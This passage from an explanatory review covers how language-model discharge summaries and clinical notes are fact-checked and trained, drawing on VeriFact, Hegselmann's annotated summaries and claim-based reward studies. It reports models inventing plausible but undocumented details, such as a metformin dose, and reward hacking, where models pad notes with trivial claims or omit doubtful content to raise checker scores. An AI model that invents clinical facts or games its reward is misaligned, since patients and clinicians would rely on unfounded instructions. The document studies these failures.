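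The 25 clinicians, all authors of the study, saw one statement at a time and did not know who had written it. They spent 1,618 hours on almost 40,000 labels, or about two and a half minutes per label. Each statement received the label that most of its three clinicians chose. On 478 statements, all three chose different labels, so two more physicians labelled those, and a third physician helped settle any remaining disagreement.

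### How much of each text the notes support

The study's agreement statistics can be used to estimate the share of supported statements. The team used Gwet's AC1, which has the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, it sets chance agreement at 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of statements that the two raters labeled Supported.

For single claims from the clinicians' text, the VeriFact checker agreed with the clinicians' final labels 79.2% of the time after the team merged the two negative labels. The AC1 was 0.61, so chance agreement must be about 0.47 and *p* about 63%. For the model's text, agreement was 89.3% and AC1 was 0.88, so *p* is about 94%. Each *p* is the average of the checker's share and the clinicians' share, so the clinicians' own figures may differ by a few points.

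| | Clinicians' text | Llama 3.1's text |
|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 334 | 164 |
| Median number of single claims | 49 | 28 |
| Estimated share Supported | 63% | 94% |
| Supported claims in a typical text | about 31 | about 26 |
| Other claims in a typical text | about 18 | about 2 |

The notes support a far higher percentage of the model's claims than of the clinicians'. But a typical clinician's text contains more supported claims than the model's, along with many more unsupported ones. A reader who wanted as many documented facts as possible would choose the clinician's text.

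The agreement statistics do not determine how the remaining claims divide between Not Supported and Not Addressed, but Not Addressed is probably more common in the clinicians' text. Across the dataset, at least one clinician chose it for 3,979 statements, compared with 3,402 for Not Supported, and clinicians agreed on it more often when a clinician had written the text.

The estimate of 63% is far above the 18.8% that Dua and colleagues found for whole discharge summaries. Chung's team checked only the narrative, chose patients with fuller records, and had clinicians look for support instead of a language model. The clinicians could also combine evidence from several notes and earlier admissions. How much of a doctor's summary counts as supported therefore depends heavily on which part researchers check, which notes they have and how they search them.

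### Why the clinicians' text has more unsupported statements

A man with pneumonia might arrive at the emergency department, where his wife lists his medicines. He then spends two days in intensive care and five on an ordinary ward, where a lung specialist sees him and his doctors change his antibiotic. On the last morning, he and his doctor agree on a follow-up plan. The doctor has read the emergency and specialist notes, talked to the patient and the nurses, and perhaps looked up an old clinic letter. The doctor can include all of this in the hospital course.

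MIMIC-III keeps only the intensive care notes and the radiology and cardiology reports from such a stay, and perhaps nobody wrote down the conversation about follow-up. A clinician who later checks the hospital course against the database will find support for the events in intensive care but not for the medicines the wife listed, the specialist's opinion or the plan. The correct label for these unsupported statements is Not Addressed, even though they are true.

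Missing notes can also make a true statement look contradicted. If the last intensive care note records a plan to finish a week of ceftriaxone, but the ward doctors switch the patient to another antibiotic the next day, the hospital course will correctly name the new drug. The only available notes list ceftriaxone, so the statement may well be labelled Not Supported.

Llama 3.1 wrote its summary from the same incomplete notes that the clinicians later used to check it, so almost everything it took from them was bound to be supported. The difference between 94% and 63% therefore mostly reflects how much each writer's sources overlapped with the notes used for checking.

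A clinician's statement labeled Not Addressed may have come from another source. The model had no other source about the patient, so a statement of its own with that label must be a guess, an inference or a misreading, unless the people checking it overlooked the evidence. The roughly two unsupported claims in a typical model summary are therefore better evidence of a problem than the 18 in a typical clinician's summary.

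A fuller database would narrow the gap but not close it, because bedside conversations often go unrecorded. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025) quotes a team at the University of California, San Francisco, that used its own hospital's records and still thought physicians might have had new information that was not in the notes. As with the radiology impressions, a fairer comparison of skill would use hospital courses that clinicians wrote from only the notes given to the models.

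### A true plan that the notes do not contain

The gap causes a different problem when the clinician's text is the reference. Suppose the man's doctor wrote four statements, and two models summarised the surviving notes. One includes only what the notes contain, while the other adds a follow-up plan because pneumonia summaries often end with one.

| Statement | In the notes? | Clinician | Faithful model | Inventive model |
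|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors treated him for pneumonia | Yes | Included | Included | Included |
| He needed oxygen for two days | Yes | Included | Included | Included |
| Doctors stopped his lisinopril because of a kidney injury | Yes | Included | Included | Included |
| He will have another chest X-ray in six weeks | No | Included | Absent | Included |
| **Share of the clinician's statements covered** | | | 75% | 100% |
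| **Share of own statements that the notes support** | | 75% | 100% | 75% |

Scoring summaries against the clinician's text makes the model that kept to the notes look incomplete and the model that guessed the plan look perfect. Checking against the notes reverses this ranking, but it also gives the doctor who knew the plan the same score as the model that guessed it.

Suppose a second patient has identical notes, but the radiologist phoned the ward about a suspicious shadow, and the doctor arranged a CT scan within two weeks. The inventive model again writes "chest X-ray in six weeks". If the patient's family doctor relies on that, a possible cancer may go unexamined for an extra month. Because the notes are identical, the model can be right about both patients only by luck. If 80% of such patients get the six-week X-ray, always guessing it raises the model's average score against clinicians'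 texts but gives the wrong plan for one patient in five.

The safest output would give the three documented facts and say that the notes do not record a follow-up plan. That last statement earns no credit under either scoring method. Training on clinicians' text could also teach a model to invent a plausible plan, so some researchers remove unsupported statements before training.

### What one clinician found in models' discharge summaries

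Rodrigues and Lopes met this problem when they compared five models in a paper published in December 2025. A clinician read the models' summaries for three randomly chosen admissions and rated their completeness, correctness and conciseness from 1 to 5. GPT-4, with one sample summary in its prompt, received a 3 on every measure for all three admissions, and no model did better on any of them. No model reliably recovered everything in the doctor's own summary, which Rodrigues and Lopes attribute partly to information missing from the notes.

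The ratings are preliminary, as the paper says, because they come from one reader and three admissions, and the models are now old. But the evidence about missing information doesn't depend on either. In the study's training data, the notes for an admission averaged 1,553 words and the discharge summary 1,803. In the test data, the averages were almost equal, at 2,078 and 2,081. A discharge summary that is longer than the notes can't be only a summary of them. Templates and repetition account for some of the length, but much of the content must have come from outside those notes.

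The study's selection of admissions probably exaggerates the gap. Rodrigues and Lopes excluded every admission with more than 7,600 tokens of notes, over half of the total, to fit the smallest models' input limits. Summaries for patients with few notes in the database are the most likely to contain undocumented information. VeriFact-BHC has the opposite bias because it required at least ten notes.

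Scores for individual sections fit the same explanation. With a sample summary in its prompt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had a ROUGE-1 of 43% for the section naming the hospital service that treated the patient, which is usually a word or two long. No model scored above 5% for follow-up instructions or 4% for discharge medications, both of which doctors often settle on the last day. The scoring method explains part of the shortfall, because a section missing from either summary counted as an empty text.

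The sample summary also raised Gemini's ROUGE-1 against the doctors' summaries from 23.3% to 30.9%, but its score against the notes on SummaC, an automatic estimate of how consistent a text is with its source, fell from 64.9% to 57.1%. This resembles the example of the inventive model. Gemini may have learned to write more like a doctor and, in doing so, to include more that the notes did not contain. This is only a suspicion, because SummaC is unreliable for long documents and the clinician gave both versions similarly low marks for correctness.

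### The VeriFact checker and the clinicians

Two and a half minutes per label is too slow for a hospital that wants to check every draft. VeriFact automates the search. It splits the patient's notes into sentences or single claims and stores them as "facts" in a searchable database. For each statement in a summary, it retrieves the most relevant facts and gives them to a language model, which chooses one of the three labels and briefly explains its choice.

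The number of facts retrieved had the largest effect on how often the checker agreed with the clinicians' final labels. Agreement was 70.9% when the checker retrieved five facts for each of the model's single claims and 88.8% when it retrieved 50. Limiting the search to notes from the current admission lowered agreement with 50 facts to 83.6%. With too few facts, the checker labels a statement unsupported even though the evidence is elsewhere in the record, as a clinician with too few notes does.

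According to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026), the *NEJM AI* version reports that VeriFact agreed with the clinicians on up to 93.2% of statements (92.7% in the preprint), while the highest agreement among the clinicians themselves was 88.5%. The preprint concludes from its figures that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at fact-checking a text.

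That conclusion compares two different quantities. The 88.5% is how often two individual clinicians agreed, so a mistake by either of them lowers it. VeriFact's figure is its agreement with a majority vote, which removes many individual mistakes. The fairer comparison is how often a single clinician matched the final label, which can be estimated from the published figures. When two clinicians outvote a third, two of the three pairs disagree but only one of the three labels differs from the majority. Apart from the few three-way splits, the share of labels that differ from the majority is therefore half the share of pairs that disagree. Pairs disagreed 11.5% of the time, and half of that is 5.75%, so a single clinician matched the final label about 94% of the time.

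| Statements | Two clinicians agree | One clinician matches the final label (estimate) | VeriFact matches the final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's text, single claims | 88.5% | 94% | 88.8% |
| Model's text, sentences | 84.7% | 92% | 92.7% |
| Clinicians' text, single claims | 73.3% | 87% | about 65% |
| Clinicians' text, sentences | 66.6% | 83% | about 67% |

The table shows VeriFact's best figures from the preprint. It did about as well as a typical clinician on the model's sentences, about five points worse on the model's single claims, and 16 to 22 points worse on the clinicians' text. The clinicians' figures are somewhat too high because each clinician's own vote helped to decide the majority, but that is unlikely to explain the gap on the clinicians' text.

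Much of VeriFact's trouble with the clinicians' text came from confusing the two negative labels. It tended to choose Not Supported where the clinicians chose Not Addressed. When the team merged these labels, VeriFact's best agreement with the clinicians on this text rose to about 79%. The distinction matters in practice because a doctor should correct a statement that the record contradicts but may want to keep one that adds new information.

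The clinicians also had trouble with the negative labels. Among statements that at least one of them called Not Supported, pairs of clinicians agreed about a third of the time, the rate that would result if every vote split two to one. After accounting for statements on which each clinician chose a different label, all three chose Not Supported for fewer than one in ten of these statements.

Clinicians agree that most of the model's text is fine, but they often disagree about which few statements are not, the ones a safety check has to find. The overall AC1 of 0.88 for the model's single claims doesn't reflect this disagreement because AC1, like Randolph's kappa in the Med-PaLM 2 study, can stay high when nearly all statements get the same label. Cohen's kappa for these claims would be about 0.3 at most.

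A hospital would probably use a checker like VeriFact on drafts that doctors have edited. If a doctor adds something the patient said that morning, VeriFact should flag it as absent from the record, even though it may be the most useful sentence in the summary. Chung and colleagues expect the checker's agreement with clinicians to fall as doctors make more of these edits. Doctors who see many flags on sentences they know to be true might start to ignore the flags.

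### Sentences or single claims

A summary's score can change considerably depending on whether it is checked by sentence or by single claim. One of the model's summaries, about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct, has six sentences, which Llama 3.1 split into 30 claims. VeriFact labelled 27 of them (90%) Supported. It found no mention in the notes of vomiting or of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. It also rejected the claim that doctors gave him a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, since, according to the notes, they did so for a procedure.

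Two of these faults are in the first sentence and one is in the third. If a sentence counts as Supported only when every claim in it is supported, four of the six sentences (67%) pass. Seven of the nine claims in the first sentence are supported, but it is scored the same as a sentence that is entirely wrong.

Clinicians agreed more often about single claims than about sentences, whether a clinician or a model had written the text. They can disagree about how to label a sentence that is half right. Clinicians' sentences are also harder to check because of how doctors write notes. The team classed 19.8% of them as unfit for checking because they were instructions, questions, fragments or too vague to have a clear subject. For example, a doctor may write "Found to be supratherapeutic", meaning that a drug level was too high, without naming the drug. After Llama 3.1 rewrote the clinicians' text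 as single claims, only 0.4% of the claims were unfit.

Rewriting can also introduce errors. One model summary lists a chest X-ray, an ECG, CT scans and an echocardiogram, "which showed no evidence" of three conditions, including an infection around the eye. This is loosely worded but understandable. The splitting model turned it into a claim that the echocardiogram showed no such infection, which makes no sense because an echocardiogram is an ultrasound of the heart. A summary could lose marks for that claim.

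VeriFact did better on the model's text when checking sentences (92.7%) than when checking claims (88.8%), but this doesn't establish that sentences are the better unit. It checked sentences against sentences from the notes, and claims against claims. The same text yielded about 2.2 times as many claims as sentences, so 50 sentences contained much more information than 50 claims. A fairer test would provide the same number of words of evidence for both.

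Flagging single claims shows a doctor reviewing a draft where the error is. The doctor can correct "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock" more easily than a whole sentence flagged with a warning. The claim also kept the intubation and its cause together, as Iqbal and colleagues recommend, and the cause was the part the notes did not support.

### Consistency with the record and truth about the patient

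*Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* separates source support from factuality, and a check against the record measures source support. The follow-up plan was true but unsupported. A statement can also be false but supported, for example when an early note wrongly lists chronic lung disease and later notes copy the mistake. A model's statement repeating the diagnosis would get the label Supported, while a statement that the patient does not have the disease, written by a doctor who has ruled it out, would get Not Supported. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact treats the record as the truth and that an error can remain in old notes after doctors have corrected it in new ones.

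Sometimes a patient's record suggests more than one explanation. One patient arrived confused, and his physicians attributed this to an infection, while a nurse wrote that he had taken Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of his methadone. VeriFact judged the claim that the mix-up had caused the confusion. It answered Not Supported when the seven retrieved facts were in order of relevance, and Supported when the same facts were in order of time. For the second answer it cited the nurse's note, although the nurse had recorded only that he took the pill. The order of the facts made little difference to average agreement, but it can evidently change the verdict in an individual case.

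Like MedScore, VeriFact checks only the statements a text contains, so it can't assess whether a summary includes the facts it should. A hospital course consisting only of "The patient was a 77-year-old male" would be 100% supported. Llama 3.1's summaries were half as long as the clinicians', and the labels don't show whether the model left out clutter or something the next doctor needed.

This problem becomes more serious when developers train a model to raise the score, because the easiest way to do so is to leave out doubtful statements. Rose, Symons and colleagues (2026) trained a checker on VeriFact-BHC and used its verdicts to tune a summarising model, and they warn that such tuning can lead a model to include less. Detecting omissions requires someone to decide what belongs in the summary. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians name the key facts for each patient before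 grading begins.

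## Discharge instructions: what models learn from doctors' unsupported statements

Doctors' summaries used as training targets don't mark which statements came from the notes and which came from a conversation at the bedside. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, measured what a model learns from such text. They worked with *discharge instructions*, the section of a discharge summary that tells the patient in plain language what happened in hospital and what to do at home.

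The researchers started from 331,793 discharge notes in MIMIC-IV and used each note's brief hospital course as the input and its discharge instructions as the target. Software removed greetings, headings and good wishes, and discarded instructions that followed a fixed template or were very short. This left 100,175 pairs, averaging 552 words in the hospital course and 113 in the instructions.

The model sees only the hospital course, not the medication list, the test results or the rest of the note, so much of what the doctor knew counts as unsupported. Hegselmann and colleagues chose this narrow input because nobody could check 100 summaries against complete records in a reasonable time, and they acknowledge that it probably inflates the count of unsupported statements in the doctors' text.

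### Why a model learns to fill gaps

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to make the reference text as probable as possible. For an input *x* and a reference made up of the words *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, it maximises

log *p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁)

The formula has no term for whether *x* contains the fact that a word expresses. Suppose 100 hospital courses report that the patient went home on an antibiotic but not for how long. The doctors, who knew the prescriptions, told 60 patients to take the drug for five more days and 30 to take it for seven, and gave the other 10 no number. If nothing in the input distinguishes these patients, the probabilities that maximise the formula are 60%, 30% and 10%. A model that learned these probabilities would state a duration for nine patients in ten, although none of the hospital courses gives one.

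Training would also push a cautious model toward guessing. If a model assigned a probability of 98% to "no number" and 1% to each duration, its average loss (the negative of the log probability) would be 4.1, compared with 0.9 for the model that guesses. Every duration in the doctors' text was correct, but the model learns only that a duration usually comes at this point.

### What two medical students marked

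Two sixth-year German medical students who already worked in a hospital read 100 doctor-written summaries and marked every phrase that the hospital course did not support. They did not count general advice such as "Please take your medications as prescribed" as unsupported. Nine of their eleven labels were for kinds of unsupported fact.

| Label | Example of a marked phrase | In 100 doctors' summaries |
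|---|---|---|
| Condition | A broken collarbone that the hospital course does not mention | 52 |
| Procedure | A filter placed in a vein | 19 |
| Medication | Antibiotics, when the course lists only blood thinners | 34 |
| Time | Wearing a sling for "the next 6 weeks" | 35 |
| Location | Admission to a named surgical service | 29 |
| Number | A pacemaker rate of 50, when the course gives none | 7 |
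| Name | A visit from a named team of specialists | 18 |
| Word | A phrase that fits none of the labels above | 76 |
| Other | Anything else | 1 |
| Contradicted | A pacemaker rate of 50, when the course gives 40 | 15 |
| Incorrect | Permission to drive after a seizure, with no reason given | 0 |

The summaries contain 286 marked phrases, an average of 2.86 each. Only 15 of these contradict the hospital course, and none is medically wrong. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2025) warn in their description of the released data, *Medical Expert Annotations of Unsupported Facts in Doctor-Written and LLM-Generated Patient Summaries*, that unsupported statements are usually not errors, since doctors know more than what is recorded in the hospital course.

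Later users of the data can lose this distinction. *MedHal* (2025) uses the study's model-written summaries to test software that detects hallucinations. It counts a summary as non-factual if any phrase in it has one of the eleven labels, so an unsupported "mild" before "pneumonia" counts the same as a wrong dose.

The two students each spent 30 hours marking unsupported phrases, then six hours resolving their disagreements. The final marks averaged 2.86 phrases per summary. Working alone, both students had found 1.55 of these, and only one had found the rest, nearly half. A single annotator would therefore have left many unsupported phrases in the training data.

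### Training on cleaned examples

Hegselmann's team then edited the 100 summaries by hand, deleting each marked phrase or replacing it with a useful fact from the hospital course. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2, Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model, on the 100 original summaries and another on the 100 cleaned ones. They also tested three versions of GPT-4, one with five original examples in its prompt, one with five cleaned examples and one with none. All five systems wrote summaries for the same 20 new hospital courses, and the students marked them in shuffled order. The table gives averages per summary.

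| System | Unsupported or wrong facts | Missing key facts | Jargon terms | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 original examples | 2.60 | 3.77 | 1.05 | 98 |
| Llama 2, 100 cleaned examples | 1.55 | 3.73 | 1.68 | 96 |
| GPT-4, 5 original examples | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 151 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned examples | 0.40 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 159 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 165 |

After training on the original summaries, Llama 2 added unsupported facts almost as often as the doctors had. Training on cleaned summaries cut its total from 52 to 31 over the 20 summaries. Most of the drop came from conditions, which fell from 16 to 7, and medicines, which fell from 9 to 1. Contradictions rose from 3 to 4. This fits the training formula, because the doctors' summaries contained many additions to remove but very few contradictions.

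Twenty summaries is a small sample. If the two sets of summaries are treated as independent, the fall of 1.05 is only about one and a half standard errors. Both models summarised the same hospital courses, so a paired comparison might give a clearer result, but the size of the effect would still be uncertain.

GPT-4's figures correspond to 14, 8 and 9 marked phrases, and Hegselmann and colleagues call the benefit of cleaned examples marginal. GPT-4 did about as well with the cleaned examples as it did with none. If the differences are real, the original examples did some harm, and cleaning them only removed that harm.

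One of the study's examples is an invented hospital course for a woman with diabetes, which records a suggestion to increase her metformin after discharge but gives no dose. The Llama 2 model trained on original summaries told her to "increase your Metformin to 1000mg twice a day". The one trained on cleaned summaries told her to see her primary care doctor about adjusting her diabetes medicines. Both wrongly told her to keep taking antibiotics at home. Hegselmann and colleagues consider nearly all of these additions reasonable advice of a kind common in patient summaries. That seems too generous for the metformin dose, because no doctor chose it and a patient may well follow it.

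### Key facts, plain language and quality

Cleaning the training data did not make Llama 2 leave out more key facts, but the model left out many after either kind of training. It missed about 3.7 per summary, compared with about one for GPT-4.

Jargon may have increased, from 1.05 to 1.68 terms. Hegselmann and colleagues see no substantial change, but the rise is about 1.9 standard errors on the same rough calculation, so the evidence for it is slightly stronger than the evidence for the fall in unsupported facts. The replacement facts may have added jargon because they came from a text written for clinicians.

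For ratings of overall quality, the team also corrected typing errors and other flaws in a third version of the 100 summaries. Llama 2 trained on this version got a median of 4 out of 5 for consistency with the hospital course, compared with 3 for the doctors' summaries. The narrow input puts the doctors' summaries at a disadvantage on this measure. GPT-4 got a median of 5 for plain language, fluency and coherence, compared with 4 for the doctors' summaries.

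ROUGE scores ranked the systems in nearly the opposite order. LED, an older summarising model, came first with a ROUGE-1 of 43.8 after training on 80,140 of the pairs. Llama 2 scored 40.6 with 100 training examples, and GPT-4 scored 38.8 with five. Models given more of the doctors' text produced output that resembled it more closely, including the faults that the students marked.

Hand-editing is feasible for 100 summaries but not for 100,000. Hegselmann's team tried using GPT-4 to find the unsupported phrases in the doctors' text. With the best prompt, about 20% of the phrases GPT-4 flagged matched the students' marks, and it found about 21% of the marks.

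### Rewriting references instead of cutting them

Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, had already tried to repair references automatically. They used hospital courses from MIMIC-III, with the earlier notes from each stay as the source. A sentence counted as supported if software could match all its medical terms to the notes and its overall meaning was close enough to that of the best-matching source sentences. By this test, 59% of about a million sentences were unsupported.

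Discarding every reference with too many unsupported sentences would leave little to train on. Deleting the sentences themselves would leave gaps. Adams and colleagues trained a model to rewrite them instead. No examples of good rewriting existed, so they made some by working backwards:

1. They took the supported sentences and had a model corrupt them, for instance by swapping in medical terms from similar sentences.
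2. They trained a second model to restore the original sentence from the corrupted one and the matching notes, and to avoid producing corrupted sentences.
3. They gave this model the truly unsupported sentences. It wrote ten versions of each, borrowing more or less from the notes, and software picked the best-supported version.

They then trained summarising models on the original references, on only the well-supported ones, or on all the references after rewriting. The table gives results only for the rewriting strategy that an experienced clinician also rated.

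| References used for training | Medical terms not in the notes | Supported reference terms covered | Consistency, 1–5 | Coherence, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 36.8% | 48.2% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Well-supported ones only | 18.4% | 46.9% | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Rewritten | 5.6% | 57.1% | 3.5 | 2.7 |

The drop from 36.8% to 5.6% is partly a result of how it was measured, because much the same matching of medical terms was used both to choose which sentences to rewrite and to score the results. The clinician's ratings, which don't depend on that matching, show a large gain in consistency over the original references but only a small one over filtering, and they cover just ten patients. Coherence fell, perhaps because the method rewrites each sentence separately.

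The paper's showcase example illustrates a risk of rewriting. A doctor had written that a patient with a cough received two kinds of Robitussin, a cough medicine. The notes did not mention Robitussin, so the model replaced the sentence with one stating that "she was on BiPAP and had a cough" when she reached the ward. BiPAP is a machine that helps a patient breathe through a mask. Adams and colleagues present the new sentence as supported. The notes do mention BiPAP, but according to them, the emergency staff had taken her off it before the transfer, and she spent the night on ordinary oxygen. The rewriting therefore appears to have replaced a probably true statement with a false one.

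### Discharge Me! and clinicians' text as written

Cleaning the references makes sense only if the score also stops rewarding similarity to the uncleaned versions. The largest public competition on this task left the clinicians' text as it was. *Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes "Discharge Me!", in which 16 teams generated the hospital course and discharge instructions for patients admitted through the emergency department. The data covered 109,168 admissions from MIMIC-IV, and teams were ranked on 250 hidden cases. The overall score was the average of eight automatic measures, including ROUGE, BERTScore and MEDCON, which compared the generated text with the clinician's section.

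Teams could use the rest of the discharge summary as input, which supplies some of the facts missing from Hegselmann's narrower input. But it can also include sections that a doctor would not yet have written. Xu and colleagues asked teams to justify using such sections, but they admit that they could not police this use.

Six clinicians then rated the output of the top six teams from 1 to 5.

| Team | Automatic score | Clinicians' average | Hospital course | Instructions |
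|---|---|---|---|---|
| WisPerMed | 0.332 | 3.38 | 3.29 | 3.49 |
| HarmonAI Lab at Yale | 0.300 | 2.90 | 2.44 | 3.52 |
| aehrc | 0.297 | 2.79 | 2.10 | 3.69 |
| EPFL-MAKE | 0.289 | 2.72 | 2.58 | 2.91 |
| UF-HOBI | 0.286 | 2.58 | 2.49 | 2.70 |
| de ehren | 0.284 | 2.34 | 2.27 | 2.43 |

The clinicians' overall ranking matches the automatic one, but their rankings of the separate sections do not, so the overall match is weaker support for the automatic score than it seems. The team aehrc wrote the best discharge instructions of the six teams and the worst hospital courses, and its third place overall is an average of the two.

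The clinicians' ratings also depended on the references. Reviewers saw the clinician's version of a section next to the model's, and rated completeness by how much of the reference's important information the model had included. A system could therefore get lower scores from both the software and the clinicians for leaving out a fact that its input did not contain. When reviewers compared the two versions overall, no team's average reached the midpoint of 3 for either section.

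WisPerMed, which later came first at writing answers in ArchEHR-QA, won with a system that ran several models and took the text from the highest-ranked one whose output had between 100 and 180 words. The team limited the length because it had noticed that longer texts often contained hallucinations or repetition. The limit may have made the output more faithful, but a short summary could meet it whether or not the record supported the summary's content.

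### Rewards computed from claims

Another option is to train the model on a checker's verdicts instead of the clinician's text. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* for notes that summarise doctor-patient conversations. They used an existing evaluation method, DocLens, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the checker.

Before training, GPT-4o lists the claims in each conversation, and the team stores the lists. During training, the model writes three notes for each conversation, and GPT-4o lists the claims in each note. Recall is the share of the conversation's claims that the note entails, and precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation entails. The reward, *r*, is ten times the F1 score of recall and precision.

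The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each note with the others in its group. It maximises the average of log *p*(note | conversation) × (*r* − *r̄*), where *r* is the note's reward and *r̄* is the group's mean reward. If three notes have rewards of 7, 8 and 9, the mean is 8, so training makes the note with 7 less probable and the note with 9 more probable, and does neither to the note with 8. In one variant, any note with an F1 below 0.6 gets a reward of zero.

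The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 800 conversations and tested it on 200 others and on ACI-Bench, one of the datasets in Van Veen's study.

| Test set and model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out conversations, before training | 84.4% | 64.6% | 73.2% |
| Held-out conversations, after training | 89.9% | 69.2% | 78.2% |
| ACI-Bench, before training | 88.6% | 65.2% | 75.3% |
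| ACI-Bench, after training | 90.8% | 69.7% | 78.8% |

The share of unsupported claims fell by about a third on the held-out conversations and by a fifth on ACI-Bench. Recall also rose, so the model did not gain precision by writing less. The threshold variant reached nearly the same scores in two passes through the data instead of three.

These scores come from the same kind of checker that supplied the rewards, so they show that the model learned to satisfy that checker. No clinician read the notes, but the team used GPT-5 as an outside judge to compare those written before and after training. GPT-5 chose the trained model's notes more often for completeness and brevity, and counted fewer hallucinations in them. It chose the two about equally often for factuality, although the paper's abstract lists factuality among the gains.

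The reward weights all claims equally, which could teach a model to pad its notes. Suppose a conversation contains 40 claims. A brief note with only the 20 that matter has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%, and scores 6.7. A longer note adds ten minor details from the conversation and wrongly states that the patient has no allergies. Its precision is 30/31 and its recall 75%, so it scores 8.5, and training would favour it despite the dangerous mistake.

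Researchers have seen such padding outside medicine. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), one method's reward rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims in a biography. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model trained with rewards for factual accuracy and detail padded its answers with general true statements, and its win rate against the untrained model fell to 36.9%. Rewarding both factual accuracy and relevance raised the win rate to 54.4%. A checker that looks for evidence has a similar weakness. The developers of *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a medical reasoning system, limit how much it may retrieve because it could otherwise cite so many observations for each claim that at least one would be bound to fit.

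Jhaveri's method also checks notes only against the conversation. If a doctor hears a heart murmur but doesn't mention it aloud, a note that includes the murmur scores lower on precision. Hegselmann's cleaned summaries have the same limitation, because they leave out what the doctor knew from other sources.

### Preference pairs from corrected summaries

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, reused Hegselmann's task and data. In their method, a model writes a summary, a detector marks suspect phrases, and the model revises them. Detection and revision repeat until the detector finds nothing more or a fixed limit is reached. The first draft and the final version then form a preference pair, with the final version preferred, so nobody has to label anything.

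The team trained models on these pairs with direct preference optimization. For each pair, this method raises the probability of the revised summary relative to the draft's. It maximises

log σ(β × [log *p*(revised)/*p*₀(revised) − log *p*(draft)/*p*₀(draft)])

where *p*₀ is the probability under the model before training, β controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A doctor's summary appears nowhere in the formula.

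They tried two detectors. The first, MedCat, looks up medical terms and flags those in the summary that it can't match to the hospital course. The second is a language model with instructions based on Hegselmann's labelling rules. Clinicians who did not know which system had written each summary counted the errors using the same eleven labels. The table gives totals for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total |
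|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned on doctors' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revises its own draft, no detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revises with MedCat | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Revises with the language model detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Trained on preference pairs from MedCat | 7 | 8 | 15 |

The second row fills a gap in Hegselmann's study, which did not test Llama 2 without fine-tuning. Training on doctors' summaries nearly doubled the errors. Unsupported procedures rose from 2 to 11 and unsupported medicines from 1 to 8, while contradictions hardly changed. If there was one summary for each of the 20 different hospital courses in the test set, the 57 errors would average 2.85 per summary, compared with the 2.86 that Hegselmann's students found in the doctors' own text. The training formula predicts this match, but its closeness is partly luck, since different people marked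 the errors. The clinicians also rated the model's summaries as more fluent and coherent than those it wrote before fine-tuning.

Training on preference pairs cut the total number of errors to 15. The model's relevance rating, which reflects how many key points a summary includes, rose from 3.23 to 3.90, so it does not seem to have reduced errors by leaving things out. The same training halved the errors of a smaller Llama model, from 26 to 13, but made little difference to Google's Gemma 3, which went from 15 to 13. Only one clinician counted the errors for these two models.

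All of the improvement on Llama 3.1 8B came from a drop in unsupported statements. Contradictions stayed at 8 and now make up more than half of the errors. This may be because MedCat flags only medical terms that are missing from the source. If doctors stopped metformin during the hospital stay and the summary includes an instruction to continue it, MedCat flags nothing, because metformin appears in both texts. A model that learns from such a detector could learn to avoid terms missing from the source without learning to use the remaining terms correctly. This can't be the full explanation, because revising with MedCat left only one contradiction, and counts this small can change by chance.

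Over many training pairs, the detector's false alarms could teach a model a different error, which is to treat clinicians' terms as safer than patients' words. In Hegselmann's tests, only 3.4% of the phrases that MedCat flagged in model-written summaries matched the students' marks. Some of the other flags may have fallen on plain-language versions of technical terms, such as "water pill" for Lasix. The revision prompt also favors clinicians' terms, because it instructs the model to "prefer terms and values exactly as stated" in the hospital course.

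Seethakantha and colleagues rated consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance but did not include Hegselmann's rating for plain language, so their results would not show such a drift. They could detect it by counting the jargon in the summaries they have already collected.

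## MedFactEval: language models as graders in place of clinicians

Clinicians counted the errors in Seethakantha's summaries by hand. That is feasible for a small test set, but a hospital would have to repeat the work for every new model and prompt. Paying clinicians to grade is also expensive. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, report that Rwandan clinicians received about $9.17 for each answer they rated, while the most expensive of five model graders cost about 12 cents per answer. *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models* points out the paradox that software intended to relieve clinicians creates extra work for those who evaluate it.

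Clinicians are also inconsistent; physicians split on more than a fifth of HealthBench's cases. Researchers therefore increasingly have clinicians write a reference, a rubric or a list of facts, and have a language model grade against it.

### Automatic measures before model graders

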